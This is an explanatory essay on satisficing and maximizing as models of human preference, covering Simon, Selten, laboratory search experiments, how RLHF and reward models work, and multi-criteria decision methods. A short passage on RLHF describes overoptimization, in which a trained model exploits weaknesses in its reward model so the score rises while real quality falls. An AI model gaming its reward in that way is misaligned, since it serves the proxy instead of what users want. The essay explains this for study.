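# Satisficing as a Model of Human Preferences in AI Alignment

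## What is satisficing, and why ask about it in AI alignment?

Satisficing means accepting an option that meets a standard of "good enough" without looking for the best. Maximizing means choosing the option that scores highest on some measure. The American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed the idea of satisficing in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, as a more realistic account of human decisions than the one most economists were using. The word, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", came a year later.

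AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. A common training method represents what people want as a single number and trains the system to make that number as high as possible. If people often want enough of something and have no use for more, a system trained this way may pursue gains that nobody wants. Some researchers also suggest that a system designed to stop at "good enough" would be safer than one that maximizes, regardless of how people's own preferences work.

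### A flat search, run twice

A renter wants to pay at most €1,200 a month and needs at least 50 square metres. Five flats become available, one after another.

| Viewing | Monthly rent | Size | Meets both limits? | Maximizer's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €1,300 | 60 m² | No | −100 |
| 2 | €1,050 | 42 m² | No | −210 |
| 3 | €1,150 | 55 m² | Yes | −50 |
| 4 | €1,100 | 62 m² | Yes | 140 |
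| 5 | €1,250 | 75 m² | No | 250 |

A satisficer checks each flat against the two limits and signs for the third. She never sees the last two or has to work out how much rent a square metre is worth to her. If she had seen flat 4 first, she would have signed for it, so where she lives depends partly on the order of the viewings.

A maximizer needs a single measure for comparing flats. Say each square metre is worth €20 a month to him, so a flat's score is 20 times its size minus its rent. He visits all five and takes flat 5, although its rent is €50 above his original limit. Because the score combines rent and space, enough extra space can make up for any overspend. He could instead treat his limits as fixed and choose flat 4, the best one within them, but he would still have to see every flat to know it was the best.

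### What Simon proposed

The theory that Simon wanted to replace treats everyone as the maximizer, with uncertainty added. It starts from a utility function, which attaches a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, each counted in proportion to its probability:

EU(option) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

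Suppose flat 4 has an 80% chance of being quiet (utility 10) and a 20% chance of being above a noisy bar (utility 0), while flat 3 is certain to be tolerable (utility 7). Flat 4 has an expected utility of 8, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would choose flat 4.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives three of them. First, the person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never form a circle. Second, for any three gambles ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as attractive as the middle one. Third, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two the person prefers.

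Simon objected to the amount of work this demands. The chooser has to attach a value to every possible outcome, rank them all consistently, and know how likely each is. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do or could do this in choices of any complexity. He had no experiments of his own and openly drew on common experience.

His replacement first reduces the payoff to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard 15,000 dollars as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon called this boundary the aspiration level, a term from psychology for the value a person treats as good enough. The chooser then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. People often examine options one at a time, and in that case they take the first that passes, because nothing they could learn afterwards would improve on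 a payoff of 1.

A satisficer with several goals sets a separate aspiration level for each. Simon's example was a person comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, which have no common unit. The renter's two limits are also separate aspiration levels.

The saving in effort can be very large. Simon tried the approach on two middle-game chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, and found that he needed to examine fewer than 100. But as Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) point out in *Simon's bounded rationality*, such general rules don't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. If there are several, the person can take the first one found. If satisfactory options prove hard to find, Simon let the aspiration level fall or let the person search more widely.

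The 1955 paper did not give any of this a name. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reports that Simon introduced the word in a 1956 article in *Psychological Review*, where he showed how an organism with very limited mental powers could survive by satisficing.

A two-valued payoff treats all satisfactory offers as equally good, but a seller with offers of 16,000 and 25,000 dollars would surely take the 25,000, even though both are satisfactory. Simon had more than one reply. One is that the seller may never hold both offers at once, because buyers turn up one by one and each wants an answer before the next arrives. In that case the seller still prefers more money, and only the search has a threshold (a fixed cut-off above which an option counts as acceptable). Another is that the seller's interest in more money may flatten so sharply beyond some price that a single step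 is a fair approximation to it, which would make the threshold part of the seller's preferences.

An appendix to the paper describes a seller who knows how likely each future offer is. This seller can calculate the acceptance price that maximizes the expected sale price. On any given day, that acceptance price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and waiting. From the outside, the seller looks just like a satisficer, taking the first offer above a cut-off, but the cut-off comes from maximizing. Simon thought real sellers rarely have the information to calculate this price, and that they start with a high one and adjust it by feel.

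### How preference-based training works

The best-known method for training AI systems on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores the language model's outputs. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

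The preferences usually come as comparisons, because judging two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. When asked who the president of South Africa was, one system answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source. The human judge preferred the second answer.

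To get from such choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's probability to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

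In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty, so that the quantity to maximize is:

average score − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from where it began. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the starting model gave a certain answer one time in a hundred and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. The setting β determines the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the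 model may drift a long way and exploit weaknesses in the reward model while getting no better at what people wanted.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a number the system is optimized for in place of what people want from it. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. In RLHF this leads to overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while results on the true goal get worse.

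RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert describes it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF is still the part that deals with preferences, so a wrong picture of preferences would do the most harm there.

### Where maximization comes in

RLHF makes an assumption about the person and another about the machine, and they are easy to run together.

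The assumption about the person is that a single score can represent what they want. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert traces the justification for this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and thinks that essentially none of its conditions hold for the people who supply the comparisons. Their preferences change over time, depend on how the question is asked, and are sometimes circular. The score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length into one number, much as the maximizing renter combined rent and space by valuing each square metre at €20.

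The way developers collect the data adds to this. Some comparison forms let the judge declare a tie, but others do not, including an 8-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the comparisons to pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" answers for training. A judge who finds both answers adequate may still have to pick one, and the data then doesn't show that either would do.

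The Bradley-Terry formula is compatible with satisficing. A reward model could give every acceptable answer the same score, and the formula would then predict that a person is equally likely to choose either of any two acceptable answers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also allows satisficing, since a utility function may be flat above some point. But standard practice does not involve looking for satisficing.

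The assumption about the machine is more explicit, because the training objective is to maximize. No score counts as good enough, and the KL penalty does not change that. The penalty depends on how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, regardless of whether its answers are already good. If the starting model finds two answers equally likely, then at the exact optimum of the penalized objective, the trained model favours the higher-scoring one by a factor of e raised to the difference in scores divided by β. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 5.2 is about seven times as likely as one that scores 5.0. The factor is the same for scores of 0.2 and 0.0. The trained model therefore still strongly favours 5.2 over 5.0, even if the user is equally happy with any answer above 4.

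### Three senses of the word

In discussions of AI, "satisficing" can mean a way of searching, a structure of goals, or a design for an agent. Each can occur without the other two, as some variations on the flat search show.

A renter who would enjoy every extra square metre might still sign for the third flat she views because each viewing takes an afternoon. Satisficing describes how she searches, not what she wants. If she handed the search to a tireless AI assistant, she would want it to keep looking, and an assistant that had learned from her past behaviour to stop at 50 square metres would serve her badly.

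Suppose another renter's employer pays his rent up to €1,200, so a cheaper flat saves him nothing. He needs 50 square metres for himself and a piano, and has no use for more. His goals are satiable, meaning that once he has met them, they give him no reason to want more of the same. He may still visit all five flats, perhaps because the letting agent booked the viewings for a single afternoon.

Giving a machine satiable goals does not make it a satisficer either. Lambert illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. No temperature gives a reward above 1, but the learning algorithm still maximizes the total reward over time. An assistant could similarly assign the piano owner's flat a utility of 1 if it meets both limits and 0 if it does not, and then maximize expected utility. It would then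 be maximizing the probability that the flat meets both limits, and it might measure the rooms again and again because it could nearly always be a little more certain.

A program can also be designed to satisfice even if its search is exhaustive and its owner would prefer the best option. Imagine one that reads every listing in the city, discards flats that break the limit on either rent or size, and picks one of the rest at random. Its owner might have liked the cheapest flat, but the program doesn't push rent or size to an extreme. Simon hinted at this use in 1955, when he wrote that a survey of definitions of rationality might suggest directions for the design of computing equipment. Engineers already do something similar on a small scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes classifiers that maximize accuracy but only have to meet set levels for false positives, coverage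 and running time. One proposal from AI safety research is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions that a trusted source might take.

The argument for such designs need not rest on human psychology. An engineer who distrusts a reward model's highest scores has a reason to build a machine that does not optimize for them, even if every person it serves is a maximizer.

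## How do aspiration levels work, and do people use them?

An aspiration level moves with experience. In Simon's account it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon described this in words, but a simple formula captures the idea:

new level = old level + s × (latest result − old level)

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the aspiration level follows events. Suppose s is 0.5 and a freelance translator regards €300 as good pay for a day's work. After a client pays her €400, her level rises to €350. If the next job pays €250, it falls back to €300. Another translator with the same tastes but better luck might turn down jobs that she accepts. A threshold inferred from someone's choices in one month may therefore be out of date the next.

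A person with several goals also needs a way to decide which aspiration level to raise or lower. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed one, aspiration adaptation theory, with Heinz Sauermann in 1962 and gave a fuller account of it in 1998.

### Selten's theory, step by step

Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, argued that nobody can meet standard theory's assumption that a decision maker's judgements are all consistent with one another. Checking many preference or probability judgements for consistency is an NP-complete problem, and no known method for solving such problems stays fast as they grow. His own theory uses neither a utility function nor probabilities.

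The decision maker has several goal variables, such as profit and market share. She wants more of each but has no rate at which she would trade one for another, so she never combines them into a single number. Each goal has a scale of discrete values, and these scales together form a grid. Her aspiration level is a point on this grid, with one value for each goal. She doesn't know in advance which points are feasible, but she can check any particular one, much as a company's management can ask its departments whether they could meet a target.

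Two further things guide her. An urgency order ranks the goals by how much she wants to raise each one next, and it can change as she moves around the grid. A retreat variable is the goal she gives ground on first if she can't have everything. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. If the current point is not feasible, lower the retreat variable by one step. Repeat until the point is feasible.
2. Try to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If that is feasible, move there and repeat this step.
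3. If it is not feasible, try the next most urgent goal, and so on down the order. After any successful move, go back to step 2.
4. When no goal can go up by a step, stop and carry out the plan.

Suppose a baker cares about her weekly profit, in steps of €100, and how many afternoons a week she can close the shop. The table gives the highest profit she could make in each of two years. She can't see the table, but her accountant can tell her whether any combination of profit and afternoons would work.

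| Free afternoons | Highest profit, year 1 | Highest profit, year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | €1,200 | €1,100 |
| 1 | €1,100 | €900 |
| 2 | €1,000 | €800 |
| 3 | €900 | €700 |
| 4 | €600 | €400 |

Profit is the more urgent goal for her while it is below €1,000. From there on, free time is more urgent.

She starts year 1 aiming for €800 and one free afternoon, which is feasible. She tries €900 and then €1,000, and the accountant approves both. Free time is now more urgent, so she asks about €1,000 with two free afternoons, which also works. She asks about a third afternoon, but the accountant says no because she could then earn at most €900. She then tries €1,100 with two free afternoons, but that isn't feasible either. She stops at €1,000 and two afternoons.

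In year 2 a rival opens nearby, and the baker loses fewer customers to it if she never closes. Last year's aspiration level is no longer feasible. If profit is her retreat variable, she lowers her profit goal to €900, which is still infeasible, and then to €800, which is feasible. She can't raise either goal from there, so she ends with €800 and two free afternoons. If free time is her retreat variable, she gives up one afternoon and then the other before €1,000 becomes feasible. She can't restore an afternoon at that profit, but she can raise her profit goal to €1,100, so she ends with €1,100 and no free afternoons.

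She never asks whether she would prefer €800 with two afternoons or €1,100 with none, which a maximizer would have to decide. Her outcome depends on her retreat variable, her urgency order and her starting point. If she had begun year 1 with €800 and three afternoons, she would have stopped at €900 and three afternoons.

The baker searches for longer than Simon's satisficer, who takes the first option that meets every aspiration level. She was already satisfied at €800 and one afternoon, but kept going because raising her aims was easy. Her goals are also not satiable, since she always welcomes more profit or more free time if she doesn't have to give up any of the other. The aspiration level is a working target that she revises, and an observer can learn little from it about how much would be enough for her.

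Selten treats risk the same way. A bank's managers might not know how likely a financial crisis is, but they don't need a probability to set an aspiration level for the highest rate of loan defaults the bank should be able to survive. A higher level means more security.

### Do people adjust their goals this way?

Selten described two experiments in his lecture. In one, participants ran a simulated monopoly for fifty periods and earned money in proportion to their total profit. They knew which variables affected which others, in what direction and whether there was a delay, but not how large the effects were. In the other, participants ran a financial institution that would very probably face at least one severe crisis. In both, software let participants choose their own goal variables, set aspiration levels and find out whether those levels were feasible.

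Participants worked with more than one goal in 92% of the periods in the monopoly and 91% in the financial institution. Their adjustments mostly followed the theory. They tended to raise exactly one goal when their aspiration level was feasible and they could improve on it, and to lower exactly one when it was not feasible. Selten reported that the theory did well even after he subtracted the share of correct predictions expected by chance, given how many outcomes the theory allows.

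The software made the theory more likely to fit, though, because it prompted people to state goals and answered their questions about feasibility, the two things Selten assumes a decision maker can do. Some participants in the financial experiment chose their investments directly, without this help. They took on more and more risk as quiet periods went by, although they had learned nothing new about crises. Those who had to set goals kept their risk steadier. If people naturally thought in terms of explicit aspiration levels, the software should have made less difference.

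Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011), in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, looked for the same pattern in strategies that people came up with unaided. They asked 53 people how they would shop for a television when prices vary from shop to shop, with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, and each visit costs 15. The best strategy is to buy at the first price below 789, no matter how many shops one has already tried, because at that price the average saving from one more visit equals the cost of the visit.

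Five judges sorted the answers. By their average count, about 28 of the 53 people described a mixed strategy of buying at once if the price was below some figure, but giving up after a certain number of shops and taking the cheapest price so far. Another 12 or so would visit a fixed number of shops, and about 8 would go by price alone. None of those 8 gave the optimal rule, but some came close with a cut-off such as 800. In a second problem, 20 people had to set the price and quality of a monopolist's product. About 15 dealt with one variable before the other, usually starting with price.

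In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, Rosenfeld and Kraus had earlier asked computer science students to write programs for the same two problems. They found elements of Selten's theory in about 73% of the 41 shopping programs and 77% of the 57 monopoly programs.

These percentages depend on a generous definition. Giving up on a target price after ten shops resembles Selten's retreat, but it involves only one real goal, spending as little as possible. The count for the monopoly also includes about 22 programs that searched for a good price and then set quality by a fixed formula, or the other way round. Rosenfeld and Kraus label these cases trivial, and without them the share falls to 39%. In 1998 Selten called his own theory a point of departure that would probably need extensive experiments before it fitted what people do.

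For the shopping problem, Rosenfeld and Kraus told 14 of the students to write the best program they could and the other 27 to imitate how they would shop themselves. The average total cost was 828 for the first group and 835 for the second, a difference easily explained by chance, while the optimal program averaged 789. Students trying to get the lowest possible cost wrote much the same rules of thumb as students describing their own habits, so a threshold in someone's strategy is poor evidence that the person wants only "enough".

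### Why final choices cannot test satisficing

Most data on choices record only what a person took. Someone might pick soup on Monday from a menu of soup, curry and pizza, then pick pizza on Tuesday from a menu of soup and pizza. A maximizer with fixed tastes would do this only if soup and pizza were exactly tied. A satisficer might do it if both dishes are good enough and she read the menu in a different order on Tuesday. Someone who takes the curry every time may be a maximizer who likes curry best, or a satisficer who finds nothing else acceptable.

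Caplin and Dean (2010) show in *Enhanced Choice Experiments* that if an observer doesn't know the order in which a person looked at the options, satisficing is compatible with any pattern of final choices. The observer can always suppose that whatever the person chose was the first option she saw and that she found it acceptable. An observer who assumes that the search order never changes can test the theory, but that is a strong assumption. The same limit applies to the comparisons that developers collect for RLHF, because they are also final choices.

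Caplin and Dean solve this problem by also recording provisional choices, meaning the option a person would take if she had to decide at that moment. Experiments can then test for satisficing. Someone who examines options one by one and remembers the best so far should only switch to something better. If she goes from soup to curry and back to soup, she is not searching in that way.

The stopping rule can also be tested. If she moves on from soup to curry, soup was not good enough to end her search. Suppose that on another day she finally chooses soup from a menu that includes curry. Since soup isn't good enough to end her search, she must have looked at the whole menu, including the curry, which she prefers. Together, these choices would contradict satisficing, but an observer who saw only the final choices would miss the contradiction.

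### An experiment that records the search

Caplin, Dean and Martin put this into practice in *Search and Satisficing* (2011) with students at New York University. The options were amounts of money, so the experimenters could assume that everyone preferred larger ones. To make the choice hard, they wrote each amount in words as a string of additions and subtractions, such as "seven plus three minus two". Lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had either 3 or 7 operations. Most amounts were small, with an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35.

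Participants started each round with an option worth $0 and could change their selection as often as they liked for up to two minutes. The computer then picked a moment at random, with earlier moments more likely, and the option selected at that moment determined the earnings for the round. Participants received the money for two rounds per session. They therefore had an incentive to always keep the best option they had found so far selected. The experiment produced 1,066 rounds from 76 students.

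The students failed to find the best option in 11% of rounds with ten short sums and in 81% of rounds with forty long sums. But for nearly 70% of the students, more than nine in ten switches were to a larger amount. Caplin and colleagues compared each student with simulated people who switched at random, and 68 of the 76 students did better than 95% of their simulated comparison group.

For these 68 students, the experimenters estimated the aspiration level in each condition. They assumed that everyone in a condition had the same level, with some random variation between decisions, and looked for the dollar value that best separated the amounts at which people stopped from those at which they went on. A round counted as a stop only if the student pressed the submit button before finding the best option.

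| Options on the list | Aspiration level, short sums | Aspiration level, long sums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A fixed aspiration level for each condition correctly described about 86% of the students' decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% for guessing. Some students followed no such rule, but leaving out the six worst cases barely changed the estimates.

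Caplin and colleagues also tested two rival explanations. One is that people search for a set time and take the best amount they have found by then. But people stopped quickly if they found a large amount right away and took much longer if they switched many times, as one would expect if they stopped based on the value they had found. The other is that people examine the whole list but make arithmetic mistakes. Mistakes large enough to explain their final choices would have led them to switch to smaller amounts far more often than they did.

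The levels fell as the sums got longer, and a theory of optimal search also implies this. If each look at another option has a cost, the best policy is to stop at the value where the expected gain from one more look equals that cost. With amounts distributed as in this experiment, and ignoring the $35 cap, the condition works out as:

4 × e^(−level / 4) = cost of one look

The level is therefore 4 × ln(4 / cost). If checking a sum costs someone the equivalent of 40 cents in effort, she should stop at about $9.20. If longer sums double the cost to 80 cents, she should stop at about $6.40.

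The formula does not include the length of the list, because having thirty more options to examine doesn't make the next one more likely to be good. Yet the students' levels rose with list length for both kinds of sum. Levels also rose in a version of the experiment that paid people for their final selection, which is the case the formula describes. In that version, the estimated levels for short sums were $10.05 with ten options and $16.38 with forty. For both levels to be optimal, checking a sum would have to cost 32 cents on the ten-option list and 7 cents on the forty-option list, although the sums were equally hard.

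Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may search long lists too much, or may be following a habit from daily life. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the range of options, and searching further through a large selection helps them learn it. The students may also have set their aspiration levels by what they expected a list to contain. With amounts drawn in this way, the best of ten averages about $11.70 and the best of forty about $17.10, and the aspiration levels for short sums are slightly below those averages. This explanation would fit Simon's idea that people come to expect more where good options are plentiful.

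In the version with provisional choices, students should also have lowered their standards as a round went on, because later selections were less and less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found little sign that they did. By contrast, *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (Brown, Flinn and Schotter, 2011) found that the lowest wage people would accept in a job-search experiment fell sharply as they searched, even though conditions stayed the same and the best policy was to hold out for a constant minimum wage. Brown and colleagues examined one possible explanation, that people respond to the search costs they have already run up. Together the two experiments suggest that people use aspiration levels but don't calculate the best ones.

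### Where a fixed level fits badly

An experiment on snack choices gave a less favourable result. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 41 students at the California Institute of Technology who had not eaten for three hours. The students first rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5. In each round, they then had three seconds to choose one from a screen of 4, 9 or 16. At the end, they could eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected round.

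The probability that participants stopped searching rose gradually with the rating of the snack they were looking at, and it never exceeded 50%. This was true even in the first two seconds, when they still had time to look further. Satisficers would almost never have stopped at a snack below their aspiration level and would always have stopped at one above it. Some participants stopped early, so they were not simply looking at as many snacks as they could either. The best-fitting model was a mixture, in which the chance of stopping rises with both the value of the best snack seen so far and the time elapsed.

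Averaging over people with different aspiration levels would turn a sudden jump into a gradual slope, but it would not easily explain why people kept looking at least half the time after they had looked at a top-rated snack. A better explanation may be that looking took so little time and effort. A glance at a familiar snack took about a third of a second, whereas a student in the other experiment had to work through a written sum.

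The two results are also fairly close. Because Caplin and colleagues allowed for random variation, their model has a sloping curve too, though a steep one. Someone who has found an amount one dollar above the estimated level has an 84% chance of stopping, which rises to 98% at two dollars above. In both experiments, a better find made people more likely to stop, but the experiments differ in how sharply that likelihood rose and in whether time also mattered.

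There is less evidence from real purchases. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) used commercial browsing data from 152,000 people to see which online bookshops people had visited in the week before buying a book. A satisficer looking for a good price should buy from the last shop visited, unless she has tried them all, and should be less likely to keep looking after seeing a low price. But some buyers went back to an earlier shop, and the price they had seen did not affect whether they kept looking. This behaviour is closer to deciding in advance how many shops to visit.

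Dean notes that the data had limited power to tell the two apart. He had to estimate prices at the other shops from their most recent sales, and he assumed that buyers cared only about price. But on average buyers paid $1.99 more than the lowest price among the shops they had visited, so they probably also valued something else, perhaps delivery or a familiar website.

### Are some people maximizers and others satisficers?

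Simon thought that everyone satisfices, because everyone has limited time and ability to calculate. Psychologists later treated satisficing as a trait that varies from person to person. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) introduced the Maximization Scale, a questionnaire that measures how strongly someone tends to want the best. Across seven samples, people with high scores were on average less happy, less optimistic and less satisfied with their lives. They also had lower self-esteem and more depression, perfectionism and regret.

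These are correlations, so they can't show that maximizing makes people unhappy. Unhappy people may search longer because they doubt their choices. The scale also has no separate measure of satisficing, so a "satisficer" is someone who scores low on maximizing.

Later critics mostly objected that the scale combines three different things: high standards, searching through many alternatives and difficulty deciding. Researchers have since built more than a dozen other scales, which weight these components differently and lead to different conclusions about well-being. Extensive searching and difficulty deciding have shown a stronger connection with unhappiness than high standards alone, which have shown little.

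Schwartz himself later accepted part of the criticism. In *On The Meaning And Measurement Of Maximization*, Cheek and Schwartz (2016) define maximizing as the goal of choosing the best option, pursued through the strategy of searching through alternatives. They regard regret and difficulty in deciding as causes or results of maximizing, no longer as parts of it. On this view, a questionnaire has to measure the goal and the strategy separately, because a person may have one without the other. For example, someone who wants the best doctor might still take the first one a friend recommends.

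The laboratory experiments on stopping studied only the strategy, not satiable goals. Their designers chose goals on which more is always better, such as dollars or the rating of a snack, because they needed to know which option was best to detect an early stop. A student who settled for $10 from a list of forty sums had found a good place to stop looking but would still have preferred $16.

An experimenter could learn about the goal by waiting until someone has stopped searching, then offering a free swap for a better option. The student with $10 would accept at once. The piano owner whose employer pays his rent and who has no use for more than 50 square metres would have no reason to accept a larger or cheaper flat.

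## How do decision methods use thresholds when several goals compete?

Multi-criteria decision analysis is the study of how to choose among options judged on several measures at once. Since the 1950s, researchers in this field have built targets and cut-offs into procedures that an organization can follow or a computer can run. These methods differ mainly in how they treat an option that does very well on one measure and badly on another.

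Suppose a school has to choose a company to cook its lunches. Staff have scored four companies from 0 to 100 on three criteria. Higher is always better, so a high price score means cheap meals.

| Company | Price | Nutrition | Taste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acorn | 95 | 75 | 20 |
| Bramble | 20 | 80 | 95 |
| Clover | 55 | 70 | 55 |
| Dill | 50 | 60 | 50 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Clover dominates Dill, but no company dominates Acorn, Bramble or Clover. Acorn is cheap, but the children would leave most of the food. Bramble's food is excellent, but the school could hardly afford it.

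### What a weighted sum can and cannot choose

The most common method gives each criterion a weight and adds up the results:

total = (price weight × price) + (nutrition weight × nutrition) + (taste weight × taste)

With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, Acorn scores highest with 68.5, ahead of Clover with 58, Bramble with 54.5 and Dill with 52. Acorn's 40-point lead over Clover on price adds 20 to its total, while its 35-point deficit on taste lowers it by only 10.5. Acorn therefore wins on price even though the children won't eat its food.

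If the school swaps the weights on price and taste, Bramble wins with 69.5 and Clover comes second again. No weights would put Clover first. Acorn's and Bramble's scores average 57.5 for price, 77.5 for nutrition and 57.5 for taste, all higher than Clover's. Whatever the weights, Acorn's and Bramble's totals therefore average more than Clover's total, so at least one of them must beat Clover.

This happens because the set of available results is not convex, meaning that some blends of two available results are not themselves available. If the school could hire Acorn for half the days and Bramble for the rest, and only the averages mattered, that blend would dominate Clover. But the school has to sign with one company, so the blend isn't available. Engineers call options like Clover "non-supported". Frommann (2026) notes in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering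 Optimization* that whether a method can reach them depends on the formula used to combine the criteria.

In *Reference Point Approaches and Objective Ranking* (2007), the Polish researcher Andrzej Wierzbicki gives a smaller example, which he credits to Pekka Korhonen. Someone choosing a life partner scores three candidates on sex appeal and intelligence. One scores 100 and 0, another 0 and 100, and the third 45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced candidate always gets 45 and one of the others always gets at least 50, so the balanced candidate never wins. Wierzbicki thinks something similar happened under a Polish law that made public bodies publish their criteria and weights before inviting bids. Officials found they had to take either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one. Some got around this by adding vague criteria such as "degree of satisfaction".

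The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends weighted sums for a wide range of public decisions, because they are simple and have a good record, and because most such decisions allow strength on one criterion to make up for weakness on another. But it recommends them only if the value people place on a gain on one criterion doesn't depend on the scores on the others. The school example doesn't meet this condition, since cheap meals are worth little if nobody eats them.

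A maximizer can also multiply price by taste instead of adding them, which gives 1,900 for both Acorn and Bramble, 2,500 for Dill and 3,025 for Clover. Clover now wins, so its problem comes from weighted sums, not from maximizing itself. Reward models can also combine qualities in more complicated ways, but developers who simply add separate scores for helpfulness and safety run into the same limits.

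### Cut-offs and priorities

Under a conjunctive rule, an option is acceptable only if it passes a cut-off on every criterion, as with the renter's limits on rent and size. With cut-offs of 50, Clover and Dill pass. Acorn fails on taste and Bramble fails on price, and higher scores on other criteria can't make up for that. The rule doesn't rank the companies that pass, so a school that signs with the first acceptable one may end up with Dill. If the school raises all the cut-offs to 65, no company passes.

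Jedidi and Kohli contrast this with a disjunctive rule, under which one satisfactory criterion is enough. They propose a more flexible rule that lets people require any number of criteria to be satisfactory and be unsure whether a given level is acceptable. If the school required a score of 50 on any two of the three criteria, all four companies would pass.

Shoppers who face hundreds of products often use conjunctive rules to eliminate most of them (Ding, Gaskin and Hauser, 2009). *A Satisficing Choice Model* reports an experiment that recorded what people looked at and what they chose. A model in which people apply a conjunctive rule and stop at a satisfactory product predicted held-out choices better than a standard multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to choices among more than two options. Like the laboratory experiments on stopping, this is evidence about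 how people search and doesn't show that their goals are satiable.

A lexicographic rule ranks the criteria by importance. In its strict form, the option that scores highest on the most important criterion wins, and the other criteria only break ties. If nutrition comes first, the school hires Bramble without considering price, because Bramble scores five points higher than Acorn on nutrition.

Targets make the rule less extreme. In the version McCarl and Spreen (1997) describe, the chooser first meets the target for the most important goal, then the next, and so on. With targets of 50, Clover and Dill meet all three. The order matters only when the targets conflict. If the school raises its targets to 60 and puts nutrition first, all four companies meet the nutrition target. If taste comes next, only Bramble remains, and if price comes next, only Acorn does. Clover misses the taste and price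 targets by only five points each, but the rule eliminates it either way.

### Votes and vetoes

Bernard Roy developed another approach, outranking, in France in the late 1960s. One option outranks another if enough criteria favour it and none opposes it too strongly. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, explains the oldest version, ELECTRE I, in which option x outranks option y if it passes two tests:

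- The criteria on which x is at least as good as y carry a large enough share of the total weight.
- On no criterion does y lead x by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold.

The weights work like votes. An option gets the same votes from a criterion whether it leads by one point or forty, so the weights don't measure how much taste is worth giving up for a given saving.

Suppose the school gives two votes each to price and taste and one to nutrition, requires three of the five votes, and sets every veto threshold at 50 points. Bramble gets three votes against Acorn, but Acorn's 75-point lead on price triggers the veto. Acorn gets only two votes against Bramble, so neither outranks the other and they are incomparable.

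Incomparability is different from a tie. The school could toss a coin if the companies were equally good, but if they are incomparable, the method gives no reason to treat them as equal, and the school may need more information. A reward model can't represent incomparability, because for any two scores, either they are equal or one is higher.

ELECTRE I is designed to produce a shortlist. No option on the list outranks another, and at least one listed option outranks each option left off. Acorn and Bramble both outrank Clover by three votes to two, and their largest deficits against it are 35 points, which is too small for a veto. They also outrank Dill, so the shortlist is Acorn and Bramble. If the school lowers the veto thresholds to 25 points, Acorn's deficit on taste and Bramble's on price become large enough to stop them from outranking Clover, so Clover joins the shortlist.

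*Multi-criteria analysis* criticizes outranking mainly because such thresholds are rather arbitrary. Bouyssou suggests finding them through imaginary comparisons. The school could imagine one company with nearly the worst possible taste score, and another with nearly the best taste score that loses to the first on everything else. If staff deny that the first company is at least as good as the second, they narrow the gap in taste until they accept that it is. The veto threshold is slightly above the remaining gap.

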